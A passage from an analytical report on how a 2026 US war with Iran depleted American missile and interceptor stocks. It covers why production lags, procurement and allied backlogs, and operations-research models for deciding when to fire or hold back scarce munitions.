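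His statement could be largely true of guided bombs, since the United States has large stocks of them, and still be wrong about Patriots. A president who is threatening an enemy also has good reason to deny a shortage. His defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has played down shortages in public but acknowledged that some munitions will take years to restock.

The anonymous officials also had an interest in citing an interceptor shortage. According to Ynet, few if any in Trump's inner circle wanted a much bigger campaign, and a shortage is a convenient argument against one. The same officials also mentioned the danger of a wider war, damage to relations with the Gulf states, energy prices and refugees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) later says the shortage reportedly persuaded Trump to call off the attack. It isn't separate confirmation, because it relied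 on the New York Times, which had first reported Caine's warning.

It is fairly well established that Caine, the most senior American officer, warned the president about interceptors in July, but much less certain that his warning decided the outcome. The episode is still some evidence that people in the American system weigh the supply of slow-to-replace weapons against the pace of strikes, since he raised the issue before the stock ran out. But the country had already used well over half of its Patriots, and his warning concerned a new offensive, so it is weak evidence of how staffs chose weapons for individual targets in March.

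### November and December

No comparable bombing campaign had followed by early December. *Trump meets with national security team* (Ravid, 2026) reported on 5 November that Trump expected to decide "soon" whether to resume the war. Two weeks later, according to *Will US strike Iran again?* (Pavithran, 2026), he put the decision off until after the New Year. He was reportedly still considering a joint operation with Israel against nuclear sites, bridges, power plants and Iranian leaders. The White House had asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies how Iran might respond, and one of its main concerns was an attack on Gulf oil and gas facilities.

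The US Navy has been blockading Iranian ports. CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December reported that US forces had redirected at least 163 vessels and had guided more than 4,000 merchant ships out through the strait in recent months, although tankers were still coming under attack. Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. Trump argued that the blockade was working well enough that the United States needed neither new strikes nor a deal.

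In March, Central Command was striking hundreds of targets every day. In the week ending 4 December, it announced that it had destroyed two mine-laying sea drones.

### How many missiles are left?

The actual munitions stocks are secret. Fox News explains that CSIS estimates them from budget documents, past purchases and reports of use. CSIS published its first figures at the April ceasefire and later raised its estimates of Tomahawk and JASSM use to reflect newspaper reports, according to a note quoted in beSpacific's *Status of key US Munitions*. The April figures for SM-3 and PrSM below are CSIS figures reported by Uncrowned Armory.

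The November figures come from J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), an automated news summary of CSIS's 10 November update. The latest estimate of the share of PrSMs used comes from *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an October analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS).

| Munition | Prewar stock | Used in the 39 days | Latest estimate |
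|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | Fewer than 840 left on 27 July; about two-thirds used by 10 November |
| THAAD | 360 in the April estimate, about 450 in a later one | 190–290 | About 250 left in late July; around half used by 10 November |
| SM-3 | – | 130–250 | About a third of SM-2, SM-3 and SM-6 stocks used by late July |
| Tomahawk | 3,100–4,500 | Over 850, later raised to over 1,000 | About a third used by 10 November |
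| JASSM | Roughly 3,300 or more (implied by use and share used) | Over 1,000, later raised to over 1,100 | About a third used by 10 November |
| PrSM | Roughly 90–155 (implied by use and share used) | 40–70 | Stock down about 45 percent (October) |

The Patriot figures are consistent with the course of the war. Two-thirds of 2,330 is about 1,550, which suggests that US forces fired between 120 and 490 after the April ceasefire. Army Times (2026) reports that CSIS already put the total at 65 percent at the end of July, so US forces had fired nearly all of these by then. Another CSIS commentary gives only "about half" for Patriot, but it uses that one round figure for three munitions.

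The figures for THAAD interceptors are inconsistent unless CSIS changed its estimate of the prewar stock. If the United States started with 360 and fired at least 190, it had no more than 170 at the ceasefire. Yet CSIS put the stock at about 250 in late July, after more fighting. Axios gives a prewar figure of about 450, which would resolve most of the discrepancy. The apparent recovery between April and July therefore probably reflects a revised estimate rather than new interceptors. Small Wars Journal counts only 13 THAAD radars and points out that the interceptors are useless without them.

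Reports conflict on how many PrSMs the United States used. Reuters reported on 4 August that it had used "virtually all" of its PrSMs and of ATACMS, the older missile that PrSM replaces, while CSIS and IISS both put PrSM use at about half. Semafor summarised the Reuters report as covering nearly all of the country's highly accurate long-range missiles, which can't be right if about two-thirds of the Tomahawks and JASSMs remain. The PrSM stock was small because the Army had only begun buying the missile in fiscal year 2023. It ordered 964 between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, several times the number it had before the war, and CSIS expects these orders to refill the stock quickly.

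The estimate that the United States used a third of its Tomahawk missiles depends on how many it had at the start. Axios cited the Washington Post's range of 3,100 to 4,500. The United States fired more than 1,000, which is about a third of the low figure but less than a quarter of the high one.

National totals also don't show where the missiles are. By August the Pentagon had moved weapons from Asia and Europe to refill its stocks in the Middle East, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The types of interceptor fired at Iranian missiles also defend American bases and allies in the western Pacific, so the shortage there could be worse than the totals indicate.

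In its November update, CSIS still judged the stocks sufficient for Iran, but wrote that "there is great concern" about a war with China. It considers interceptors the most serious problem because nothing else can replace them. For ground attack, the United States has many weapons with ranges under 300 miles that are as accurate and powerful as its long-range missiles. US aircraft could use them over Iran after about a week. China's far more extensive air defences would take much longer to break down, so US forces might have to keep firing long-range missiles for much longer than they did in March.

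## Why can missile production not follow the pace of strikes?

American factories kept making missiles throughout the Iran war, but so few that they hardly affected how long the stocks would last. Counting their output changes the earlier formula for days until empty only slightly:

- time to depletion = stock ÷ (use rate − production rate)

CSIS put the prewar stock of Tomahawks at about 3,100, according to *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report* (Altman, 2026). US forces fired about 94 a day in the first four days of the war. At that rate, the stock would have lasted 33 days without new production. A factory making 200 Tomahawks a year, or roughly one every two days, would have added about five hours. Raytheon, the manufacturer, plans to expand to more than 1,000 a year, which would have added only about a day. To keep up with the opening rate,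 it would have to build about 34,000 a year.

Production during a war is so small that the stock left at the end depends on how many missiles a force fires and hardly at all on how quickly it fires them. If the United States had fired 1,000 Tomahawks in ten days instead of 39, its shortage would have been almost the same, because factories made only about 16 new missiles in the extra 29 days. A faster campaign therefore depletes the stock more only if it raises the total number fired, for example because staffs in a hurry use cruise missiles where cheap bombs would do.

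### The first 96 hours

The figures for the opening days come from the Payne Institute, a research centre at the Colorado School of Mines, whose study FPRI published in March. Its researchers kept a ledger that combined public reports of the war with expert checks. They estimated that the United States, Israel and their allies used about 5,197 munitions of 35 types in 96 hours, and that replacing them would cost $10–16 billion. The ledger is proprietary, so outsiders can't check the entries, and the method isn't precise enough to support a total as exact as 5,197.

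The study's figures gave 53 months for replacing the Tomahawks. For Patriots, the same division gives:

- 943 ÷ 620 a year = 1.52 years, or about 18 months, if all output goes to restocking

The 943 Patriots include those fired by the Gulf states, which used nearly twice as many as American forces did. The United States and the Gulf states buy from the same production line as Ukraine's supporters and many other countries, so replacing the missiles would take at least 18 months. The study's replacement time for Tomahawks is probably too long. It is based on 85 missiles a year, which is close to the average American order, but CSIS puts recent production at just under 200. At 200 a year, replacing 375 missiles would take about 23 months.

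The study also uses a measure called "ops-to-depletion", which divides the prewar stock of a weapon by the number used in the first 96 hours. For the Tomahawk it is about 8.5, so the stock could have supplied about eight and a half 96-hour openings like this one. The measure is useful for judging whether the United States could fight another war that began just as intensely. Multiplying 8.5 by four days gives the 34 days quoted earlier.

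As a forecast, the 34-day figure was badly wrong. At the opening rate, the Tomahawks would have run out on 3 April, but about two-thirds were left at the ceasefire a few days later. At the campaign's average rate, the stock would have lasted about four months. Interceptors also lasted longer than they would have at the opening rate, because Iran's daily missile attacks fell by about 90 percent after the fifth day and its drone attacks by 83 percent.

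Their depletion dates also contain a mistake in the other direction. They write that Israel had used over half of its Arrow interceptors in four days and, at the same rate, would run out in another eight, on about 12 March. But if half the stock lasts four days, the other half lasts another four, until 8 March. The eight days cover the whole prewar stock, including the interceptors Israel had already fired.

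### One missile's supply chain

Lockheed Martin builds the newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE. Boeing supplies the seeker, the device in the nose that guides the missile to its target. According to FPRI, the supply of seekers limits how many interceptors Lockheed can build. A Polish factory has begun to supply launch tubes, but more tubes won't increase production while Lockheed is waiting for seekers.

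The rocket motor behind the seeker burns solid fuel, which needs an oxidiser, ammonium perchlorate. The only American source is a plant in Cedar City, Utah, and FPRI calls this reliance on one plant the biggest vulnerability in the supply chain. The quantity seems manageable, since by FPRI's figures replacing everything fired in the first four days would take 600 tons, or 6.7 percent of the plant's annual capacity. The danger is that an accident could close the plant, which would stop production of every solid rocket motor in the country.

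Missile electronics and magnets contain gallium, neodymium and dysprosium. The raw minerals in a Patriot are worth perhaps $5,000 to $15,000, a tiny part of its cost, so the concern is supply rather than price. China produces 98 percent of the world's gallium and restricts its export. FPRI treats this as a serious limit on missile production, but it also estimates that all 5,197 munitions would need only about 18 kilograms of gallium, which a modest reserve could cover. The argument is stronger for radars, since a large early-warning radar that Iran hit in Qatar contained about 75 kilograms.

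Two other Tomahawk components each come from a single supplier. Williams International in Michigan makes the small turbofan engines for most American cruise missiles, so a large order for one type of missile can delay another. The explosives for the warhead, RDX and HMX, come from an Army plant in Tennessee that dates from the Second World War. As of 12 March, almost two weeks into the war, that plant had received no orders to increase production.

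All these factories need welders, technicians and engineers with unusual skills. The workforce is small and ageing, and new hires need training before they can build anything.

### Why money takes years to become missiles

Missile production has bottlenecks, just as the targeting cycle does. If the government pays to double the supply of seekers, production rises only until the factory runs short of something else, perhaps rocket motors. The government has to expand the whole supply chain, and some suppliers may not begin until they are sure the orders will last.

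Even existing factories can't speed up right away. The Pentagon's budget papers give an "economical" rate for each weapon, based on one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week, and a maximum rate with several shifts. CSIS describes moving to the maximum rate as expensive and slow because companies have to hire people and clear up shortages at their suppliers.

Companies also fear building plants only to see "the contracts dry up because the conflicts have ended", Mark Cancian, a co-author of the CSIS estimates, explained in Federal News Network's *closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years* reports that Pentagon officials accept some of the blame, because the department used to award short contracts with no assurance of more. *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, by Rumbaugh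 and Karako, also lists cyclical demand among the obstacles to higher output. Missile and rocket-motor companies, which would benefit from longer contracts, helped to pay for that study.

Paying for a factory doesn't guarantee output either. In late 2022 the Army hired General Dynamics to set up an artillery-shell plant in Mesquite, Texas, knowing that the project was risky. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Army had decided to put no more money into the line and to manage with two lines instead of three. The company was finishing the line at its own expense, mainly to serve foreign customers.

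The wait between a budget and a missile has three parts. CSIS gives the example of the JASSMs in the budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026:

1. The Pentagon takes about six months to negotiate and sign a contract.
2. The first missile arrives 36 months later.
3. The rest of the batch arrives over another 11 months.

The last of these missiles would therefore arrive in about March 2031. Advanced missiles and interceptors in general take 25 to 51 months to manufacture, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*.

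Missiles that arrive now come from orders placed years ago. US forces fired somewhat over 1,000 each of Tomahawks and JASSMs at Iran. CSIS expected the JASSM stock to recover within about a year, more than three years before the Tomahawk stock, which would take until late 2030. The JASSM stock would recover sooner because the Air Force had bought nearly 500 a year for a decade in peacetime, and the factory was already working at close to its maximum rate.

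### What the government has ordered

The administration asked Congress for far more missiles in fiscal year 2027 than the year before. The request for Patriots rose from 341 to 3,203, for THAAD interceptors from 37 to 857, and for Tomahawks from 57 to 1,049. The Pentagon has also signed framework agreements under which manufacturers expand their factories because they expect purchases for up to seven years.

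The table combines the planned capacity with the dates when CSIS expected in May that stocks would return to their prewar level.

| Missile | Recent output per year | Planned capacity per year | Prewar stock regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Under 200 | Over 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | End of 2029 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | 600–650 | 2,000 | After May 2029 |
| SM-6 | – | Over 500 | Early 2029 |
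| SM-3 | – | Two to four times the current rate | Early 2029 |
| JASSM | About its maximum | – | By about mid-2027 |
| PrSM | – | About 550 | By about mid-2027 |

These dates come from the Pentagon's delivery schedules. Expanding production faster could bring some of them forward, but the fighting since May has probably pushed the Patriot date back. CSIS expects that building the larger stocks war planners want will take several more years after these dates.

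By a rough calculation, expanding Patriot production on schedule would let the United States replace the missiles it has fired about two years sooner, but it would not bring much relief in 2027. The United States had fired about 1,550 by November and normally receives half of each year's production. If output stayed at 650 a year, replacing those missiles would take until late 2031. If output rose in equal steps from 600 in 2026 to 2,000 in 2030, the United States would have replaced them by the middle of 2029.

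Some of the money has arrived. CSIS lists contracts worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriots, up to $35 billion for THAAD and $22.9 billion for Tomahawks, all signed between June and August 2026. Companies with framework agreements reported spending 31 percent more on plant and equipment in the second quarter than a year earlier, although that includes some of their civilian business.

Funding for 2,936 of the 3,203 Patriots was less certain because it depended on a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. By early December, Republicans had failed to agree on the administration's $350 billion reconciliation request, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Hegseth presses Congress for funding as Pentagon identifies $45 billion munitions gap* (2026). The Pentagon's comptroller said the department needed another $45 billion for munitions for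 fiscal years 2026 and 2027. Both parties wanted to spend more on munitions but disagreed on how much, and Democrats wanted limits on offensive operations against Iran in return for their votes. Most of the wait for these missiles can't begin until someone pays for them, so CSIS's judgment in May that the problem was time and no longer money now looks too optimistic.

Management is also a problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *DOD Munitions* in November that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production and funding to the number of munitions it needs, and no office in charge of fixing shortages. The Pentagon set up a Munitions Acceleration Council in July 2025, but John reports that it still had no signed charter 16 months later. GAO also found that the Pentagon did not regularly check its central munitions database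 against the services' own inventories. Senior leaders may therefore be making decisions with outdated counts.

GAO warns that without a plan, the Pentagon could also buy too many of some weapons. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Rebuilding Munitions Stockpiles Shouldn't Break the Bank* (2026) that Congress should restock carefully and not use the shortage as an excuse for a soaring defence budget. *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers the proposed increase in munitions spending necessary but insufficient. The two positions are compatible if much of the defence budget goes to things other than munitions.

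### Cheaper missiles

Weapons designed for mass production could arrive sooner. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements for about 10,000 ground-launched cruise missiles by the start of 2030. The manufacturer Anduril is due to deliver the first 1,000 of its model in 2027, while a new Tomahawk takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. The Air Force plans to request over 27,000 inexpensive air-launched cruise missiles over five years.

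US forces have already used one cheap weapon, the LUCAS attack drone, against Iran. LUCAS is a copy of Iran's Shahed-136, costs about $55,000 and can fly 500 miles. Admiral Cooper told senators that it had "flipped the cost curve" by making Iran use more expensive weapons against it. The Pentagon has not released a full assessment of the drone's performance. LUCAS cannot replace every Tomahawk, because a slow drone with a small warhead can't destroy a hardened bunker.

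Cheap interceptors exist for drones. The Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors, at under $10,000 each, to counter Iranian Shaheds. Ballistic missiles are much faster, and the programs to develop cheaper interceptors against them are less advanced. The Missile Defense Agency hopes to get the price below $750,000 each but has not yet fielded such a weapon. The new factories are therefore likely to relieve the shortage of strike weapons before the more serious shortage of interceptors. Experts quoted in *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) did not expect the cheaper weapons or the new agreements to solve the problem immediately.

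### Allies in the queue

The calculations for American stocks don't account for allies that buy missiles from the same factories. John cites an estimate that allies were already waiting for about 1,600 Patriot missiles before the war. If they receive half of an annual output of 650, clearing that backlog would take almost five years. The United States can rebuild its stocks faster by taking a larger share, but allies would then wait longer.

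The Pentagon appears to have moved its own THAAD orders ahead of allies', according to CSIS. Earlier schedules showed no deliveries to American forces until April 2027, but newer ones show deliveries throughout 2026. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among the countries waiting, although both used up much of their stock defending themselves against Iran. FPRI estimates that the Gulf states' lower place in the queue adds six to twelve months to their wait for Patriots.

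Japan may receive its 400 Tomahawks late, even though it has already modified a destroyer to fire them. In May the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators that the United States was pausing arms sales to Taiwan to keep enough munitions for the Iran war, according to Altman. Ukraine depends on Patriots to stop Russian ballistic missiles, but in December NBC reported that Hegseth was holding up 60 that NATO countries had paid for, according to The New Voice of Ukraine.

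More factories abroad would eventually increase missile production. Germany and the United States agreed in September to make Germany an additional production hub for scarce American weapons, including Patriot interceptors (Sprenger, 2026, *Germany, US to expand shared production of Patriot interceptors, strike missiles*). But a German assembly line will need seekers and rocket motors, and if these come from the same American suppliers, the line will add little output until those suppliers expand.

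The interceptor shortage is most dangerous in the western Pacific. In *Theater Missile Defense Inventory*, a study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Fein (2026) concludes that at current interceptor levels China could put the main American air base on Guam out of action within days. US forces could attack Chinese launchers, as they did Iranian ones, to reduce the number of missiles they have to intercept, but that would mean striking the Chinese mainland and using long-range missiles that are also scarce.

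CSIS is less pessimistic about the chance of such a war. It argues that American forces have just shown great skill in combat, while China has not fought a major war since it performed poorly against Vietnam in 1979. CSIS thinks this difference may deter China until the stocks recover, though nobody can measure the effect. China's leaders may give more weight to the shortage of interceptors, and they know from public budget documents roughly when it will end.

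## When should scarce munitions be fired, and when held back?

A Tomahawk fired at Iran can't be used in the Pacific, and CSIS does not expect the Tomahawk stock to recover until late 2030. A commander who uses scarce missiles is therefore betting that today's targets matter more than whatever the country may need to hit before then. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, have studied versions of this choice since the 1950s. They have found that the best plan can range from firing everything on the first day to firing almost nothing, depending on the numbers used.

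### Assigning weapons to targets

The simplest version ignores time. A staff has a list of targets and a stock of several types of weapon, and must decide how many of each type to fire at each target. This is the weapon-target assignment problem. In the notation used here, the version in Norkin (2026), *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, is:

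- minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ
- while keeping Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for each type of weapon j

Vᵢ is the value of target i, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type j destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of those weapons that the staff fires at it. The second line keeps the total number of type j weapons fired within the stock, Dⱼ. Π means "multiply together" and Σ means "add up". If each missile has a 70 percent chance of destroying a bridge, the bridge survives one missile with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Multiplying each target's value by its chance of survival and adding up the results gives the total value that the staff can expect to leave standing.

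Suppose there are two targets, worth 10 and 4 points, and every missile has a 70 percent chance of destroying either. The first missile should go to the bigger target, where it destroys 7 points of value on average. A second missile there would add only 2.1, because the first has probably destroyed the target already, so it should go to the smaller target and add 2.8. The third should go to the bigger target. *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) proves that sending each weapon where it adds most is optimal when the weapons are identical and each extra one sent to a target adds less than the last.

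The problem gets harder with several types of weapon. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general version is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and that such a method would also solve many other hard problems. Approximations make this less of an obstacle in practice. *A Target-Assignment Problem* (Manne, 1958) had already given a simpler linear version that usually comes close to the best answer. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) gives a reasonably fast method for getting as close to the best answer as the user likes, provided the number of targets is fixed.

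For a country with scarce missiles, the bigger problem is that the formula gives unused weapons no value. In the two-target example, a fourth missile adds 0.84 to the sum, a fifth adds 0.63 and a tenth adds about 0.02. Because the gain never reaches zero, the best plan under the formula always fires every missile, however little the last ones achieve.

Firing everything available is correct if no further attack will follow. A ship about to be hit by missiles has no reason to save interceptors for next month. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of defence over several rounds and requires the defender to fire its full allotment in each one. It can do so because the defender gets the same number of shots every round and has no stock to run down. One of the paper's three goals is "magazine efficiency", but this refers to avoiding surplus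 shots at a single threat.

Norkin also gives a version that charges a price, bⱼ, for every weapon fired:

- minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ + Σᵢ Σⱼ bⱼ × xᵢⱼ

If keeping a missile is worth 1, the staff in the example fires three and keeps the rest, because the fourth would destroy only 0.84. The decision therefore depends on the value given to a missile kept in reserve, and the purchase price is a poor measure of that value. A Tomahawk costs only somewhat more than a JASSM, but the Tomahawk stock will probably take years longer to recover. Until it does, a Tomahawk will be much harder to spare than its purchase price suggests.

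### What a missile is worth later

A better measure of the missile's worth is the value it would have if the force kept it. In another invented example, a commander has one missile that never misses and three days to use it. One target appears each day and is gone by the next. Its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

The solution works backward from the last day. On the third day the commander should fire at whatever appears, which yields 5 on average. Waiting on the second day is therefore worth 5, so the commander should fire only at a target worth more than that. Half of all targets qualify, with an average value of 7.5. The other half of the time, the commander waits and expects 5. Waiting on the first day is worth the average of 7.5 and 5, which is 6.25, so the commander should let any target worth less than that go.

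The general form is a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let Wₜ(n) be the value that a force with n missiles can expect to destroy from day t onwards if it always decides as well as possible. A target of value v appears, and the force fires x missiles at it:

- Wₜ(n) = average over v of the maximum over x of [ v × (1 − (1 − p)^x) + Wₜ₊₁(n − x + aₜ) ]

The first part in the brackets is what the missiles achieve today. The second is what the remaining missiles can achieve later, together with aₜ replacements that arrive before the next day. The shadow price of a missile is the value given up later by using it now:

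- shadow price = Wₜ₊₁(m) − Wₜ₊₁(m − 1)

Here m is the number of missiles the force would have the next day if it kept this one. The force should fire the missile only if firing it adds more today than the shadow price. In the three-day example, the shadow price is 6.25 on the first day, 5 on the second and 0 on the third.

These ideas are decades old. *An Optimum Allocation of Different Weapons to a Target Complex*, published in 1963, describes existing solutions that use Lagrange multipliers, the mathematical device that yields shadow prices. In *Decision rules for attacking targets of opportunity*, Mastran and Thomas (1973) worked out how valuable a target must be to justify an attack when targets soon escape and a better one may appear. In *Suboptimal decision rule for attacking targets of opportunity*, Kisi (1976) gave up some accuracy to get a very simple rule for much the same choice.

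A weapon can also have a high shadow price because it is versatile. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) gives an example with two weapons and two targets. The first weapon is certain to destroy target A and has a 90 percent chance against target B. The second has a 90 percent chance against A and can't harm B. A staff that always takes the best shot available fires the first weapon at A, which leaves no target the second can harm, and destroys one target. If the staff instead fires the second weapon at A and checks the result, it can fire the first at B if A is destroyed, or at A if not. This plan destroys 1.81 targets on average. A cruise missile is like the first weapon while enemy air defences still work, since it can reach targets that an aircraft with guided bombs can't.

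Prices also simplify planning. When a staff works from a fixed stock, every shot changes what is left for the other targets, so the staff has to plan for all of them together. Glazebrook and Washburn point out that if each weapon has a price instead, the staff can decide about each target separately. They describe a method that adjusts the prices until total demand matches the stock on average. With hundreds of targets, the fluctuations around that average matter little.

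A fast targeting cell could therefore account for a slow-moving national shortage by looking up one number per weapon. Somebody would still have to work out that number, and a headquarters that considered only its own war would set it too low, because most of the value of keeping a missile for the Pacific falls outside that war.

### The bomber problem

Klinger and Brown posed the best-known puzzle about rationing ammunition in 1968. A bomber with n missiles has to fly for t more hours. In each hour it meets an enemy plane with probability r. If it fires k missiles it survives the encounter with probability 1 − q^k, where q is the chance that a single missile fails. Kamihigashi (2016), in *41 Counterexamples to Property (B) of the Discrete Time Bomber Problem*, writes the best possible chance of arriving as a Bellman equation:

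- P(n, t) = (1 − r) × P(n, t − 1) + r × maximum over k of [ (1 − q^k) × P(n − k, t − 1) ]

Suppose q and r are both 0.5, and the bomber meets an enemy with two hours to go and three missiles left. If it fires all three, it survives this hour with probability 0.875. It is then unarmed and survives the last hour only if no enemy appears, so its chance of arriving is 0.875 × 0.5, or about 44 percent. If it fires two and keeps one, its chance of surviving this hour falls to 0.75, but its chance of surviving the last hour rises to 0.75, so its chance of arriving is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent.

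In the last hour, the bomber should fire all its remaining missiles. In one case Kamihigashi computed, where each missile fails 94 percent of the time, a bomber with 100 missiles should fire 54 with two hours left and 21 with ten hours left.

Mathematicians have proved that the bomber should never fire fewer missiles as its destination gets closer, and that with a larger stock it should hold back at least as many as it would with a smaller one. Klinger and Brown thought it "intuitively obvious" that a bomber with a larger stock should also fire at least as many, but Kamihigashi showed in 2016 that this is false. In one exception, quoted in Weber's *Unsolved Problems in OR*, a bomber with six hours to go should fire 17 missiles if it has 87, but 16 if it has 88. Kamihigashi found only 41 exceptions in almost ten billion cases, so planners can ignore them.

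*The Fighter Problem* (Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn, 2011) analyses a fighter whose goal is to shoot down as many enemy planes as it can in a given time, whereas the bomber's goal is only to reach its destination. If the fighter can't be shot down, it should still save missiles, like the bomber, and with enough time left it should fire only one at each enemy. A force that cares only about the number of kills would therefore still ration its missiles, as long as it counts later kills as well as immediate ones.

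The fighter's best choice changes if the enemy always shoots it down when it misses. If it has two missiles that are each more likely to miss than to hit, it should fire both at once, however much time remains, because if it fired only one, it would probably be shot down before it could use the other. American forces on Guam could face a similar problem. If a Chinese attack put the air base there out of action within days, they might never be able to launch missiles they had saved for the second week.

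### Ten missiles and a possible second war

The same reasoning applies to a country that may have to fight twice. Suppose it has ten missiles that never miss and faces ten targets worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. There is a 50 percent chance of a later crisis with ten targets worth 13 each, and no new missiles will arrive before then. A missile kept for the crisis is worth 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 on average, which is its shadow price. The country should fire at the four targets worth more than 6.5 and hold the other six missiles.

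| Fired now | Held | Value now | Expected value later | Total | Expected targets struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 32.5 | 72.5 | 7.5 |
| **4** | **6** | **34** | **39** | **73** | **7** |
| 3 | 7 | 27 | 45.5 | 72.5 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 65 | 65 | 5 |

The best plan strikes three fewer targets on average than firing everything, but destroys a third more value. In the half of cases where the crisis never comes, it will look like a mistake, because the country will have destroyed targets worth 34 when it could have destroyed targets worth 55, and critics can point to six unfired missiles.

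Firing one missile too many or too few loses only half a point, so a rough estimate of the danger is good enough, though a badly wrong one does more harm. If the chance of a crisis is below one in thirteen (about 8 percent), the shadow price is less than 1 and the country should fire all ten missiles. If the chance is above ten in thirteen (about 77 percent), it should hold them all. People who agree on the mathematics can therefore disagree about whether the United States should have fired 1,000 Tomahawks at Iran, because they differ on how likely a war with China is before 2030.

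How many missiles to hold depends as much on production as on the danger. If eight replacements arrive before the crisis, the country needs only two more missiles to strike all ten crisis targets. A third held missile would have no target, so its shadow price is zero. The country should therefore fire eight and hold two, for a total of 117. Firing all ten would total 107, and the cautious plan of holding six would total only 99.

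In the example, the chance of a crisis is fixed, but the country's actions now could change it. An opponent who can estimate the remaining stock might be more likely to attack once all ten missiles are gone, which is another reason to hold some. A quick success in the first war might instead deter him. Held missiles can also go out of date, or an enemy can destroy them in storage.

A staff that ranks its goals in strict order can't trade targets covered now for firepower saved for later. *Optimizing Tomahawk Strikes* (Brown, Newman and colleagues, 2005) describes a planning tool that by default ranks the number of targets covered first and remaining firepower last, so no amount of saved firepower can outweigh one more target.

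### When speed saves munitions

The strongest argument for a fast campaign is that some strikes save more munitions than they use. An enemy missile launcher that survives keeps firing, and the defenders have to fire scarce interceptors at its missiles.

Suppose an enemy has L launchers, each fires r missiles a day, and attackers destroy a fraction d of the remaining launchers every day. The number of launches then shrinks by the same fraction each day, and the total is:

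- total launches = rL + rL(1 − d) + rL(1 − d)² + … = rL ÷ d

With 200 launchers that each fire one missile every two days (r = 0.5), the enemy launches 100 missiles on the first day. If attackers destroy a tenth of the remaining launchers each day (d = 0.1), the enemy launches 90 on the second day, 81 on the third and 1,000 in all. If defenders fire two interceptors at each missile, they use 2,000, nearly the whole American stock of Patriot interceptors before the war. If better targeting doubles d to 0.2, the enemy launches 500 missiles and the defenders use 1,000 interceptors, 1,000 fewer than before.

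These rates are plausible. The Israeli military said it had disabled 70 percent of Iran's launchers by Day 16, which would correspond to about 7 percent of the remaining launchers each day if the rate was steady.

At the slower rate, each launcher fires an average of five missiles (r ÷ d) before the attackers destroy it, so hitting it before its first launch saves ten interceptors. A cruise missile is worth firing for that, even if it takes three years to replace. Destroying a warehouse sooner saves no interceptors, so striking more targets per day helps the defenders only if the attackers also destroy launchers faster.

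### What limits the saving

The enemy may run out of missiles before it runs out of launchers. If it has only 600 missiles, it fires 600 during the slower hunt rather than 1,000, and the defenders use 1,200 interceptors. During the faster hunt it still fires 500, and the defenders use 1,000 interceptors. Doubling the speed of the hunt therefore saves 200 interceptors, compared with 1,000 before. The faster hunt also leaves the enemy with 100 missiles, which it could fire in a later war if it built new launchers.

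Each further doubling of the hunt's speed saves fewer interceptors, even if the enemy has plenty of missiles, so the biggest gains come from speeding up a slow hunt. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 saves 1,000 interceptors, from 0.2 to 0.4 another 500, and from 0.4 to 0.8 only 250.

Attackers may never find some of the launchers. Suppose 50 of the 200 leave their tunnels only to fire, and always get back in time. These 50 launch 25 missiles a day until the war ends or the missiles run out, however quickly the attackers destroy the others. Doubling d then saves at most 750 interceptors.

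The enemy can also adapt. Mesic and Hamilton (2004), in a research brief for RAND, note that the success of attacks on such fleeting targets often depends on the adversary's decisions, and analyse the attacks as a two-player game. In the launcher model, if the crews hide for longer between launches, so that r and d both fall by half, the total, rL ÷ d, doesn't change. The defenders face the same 1,000 missiles over a longer period, which gives them time but saves no interceptors unless the war ends before all the missiles are fired. If the crews instead respond to a faster hunt by firing twice as often, doubling d saves no interceptors.

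Finally, the hunt also uses munitions, some of them on decoys and empty sites. Suppose that doubling the speed of the hunt takes two extra cruise missiles per launcher, or 400 in total. Firing 400 cruise missiles to save 1,000 interceptors is probably worthwhile, because interceptors are scarcer. If the enemy has only 600 missiles, the same 400 cruise missiles save only 200 interceptors, which probably isn't worthwhile. Once aircraft can fly over the launchers and use guided bombs, the hunt uses little that is scarce except flying hours, so it is worth doing even to save 200 interceptors.

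### Other ways to save interceptors

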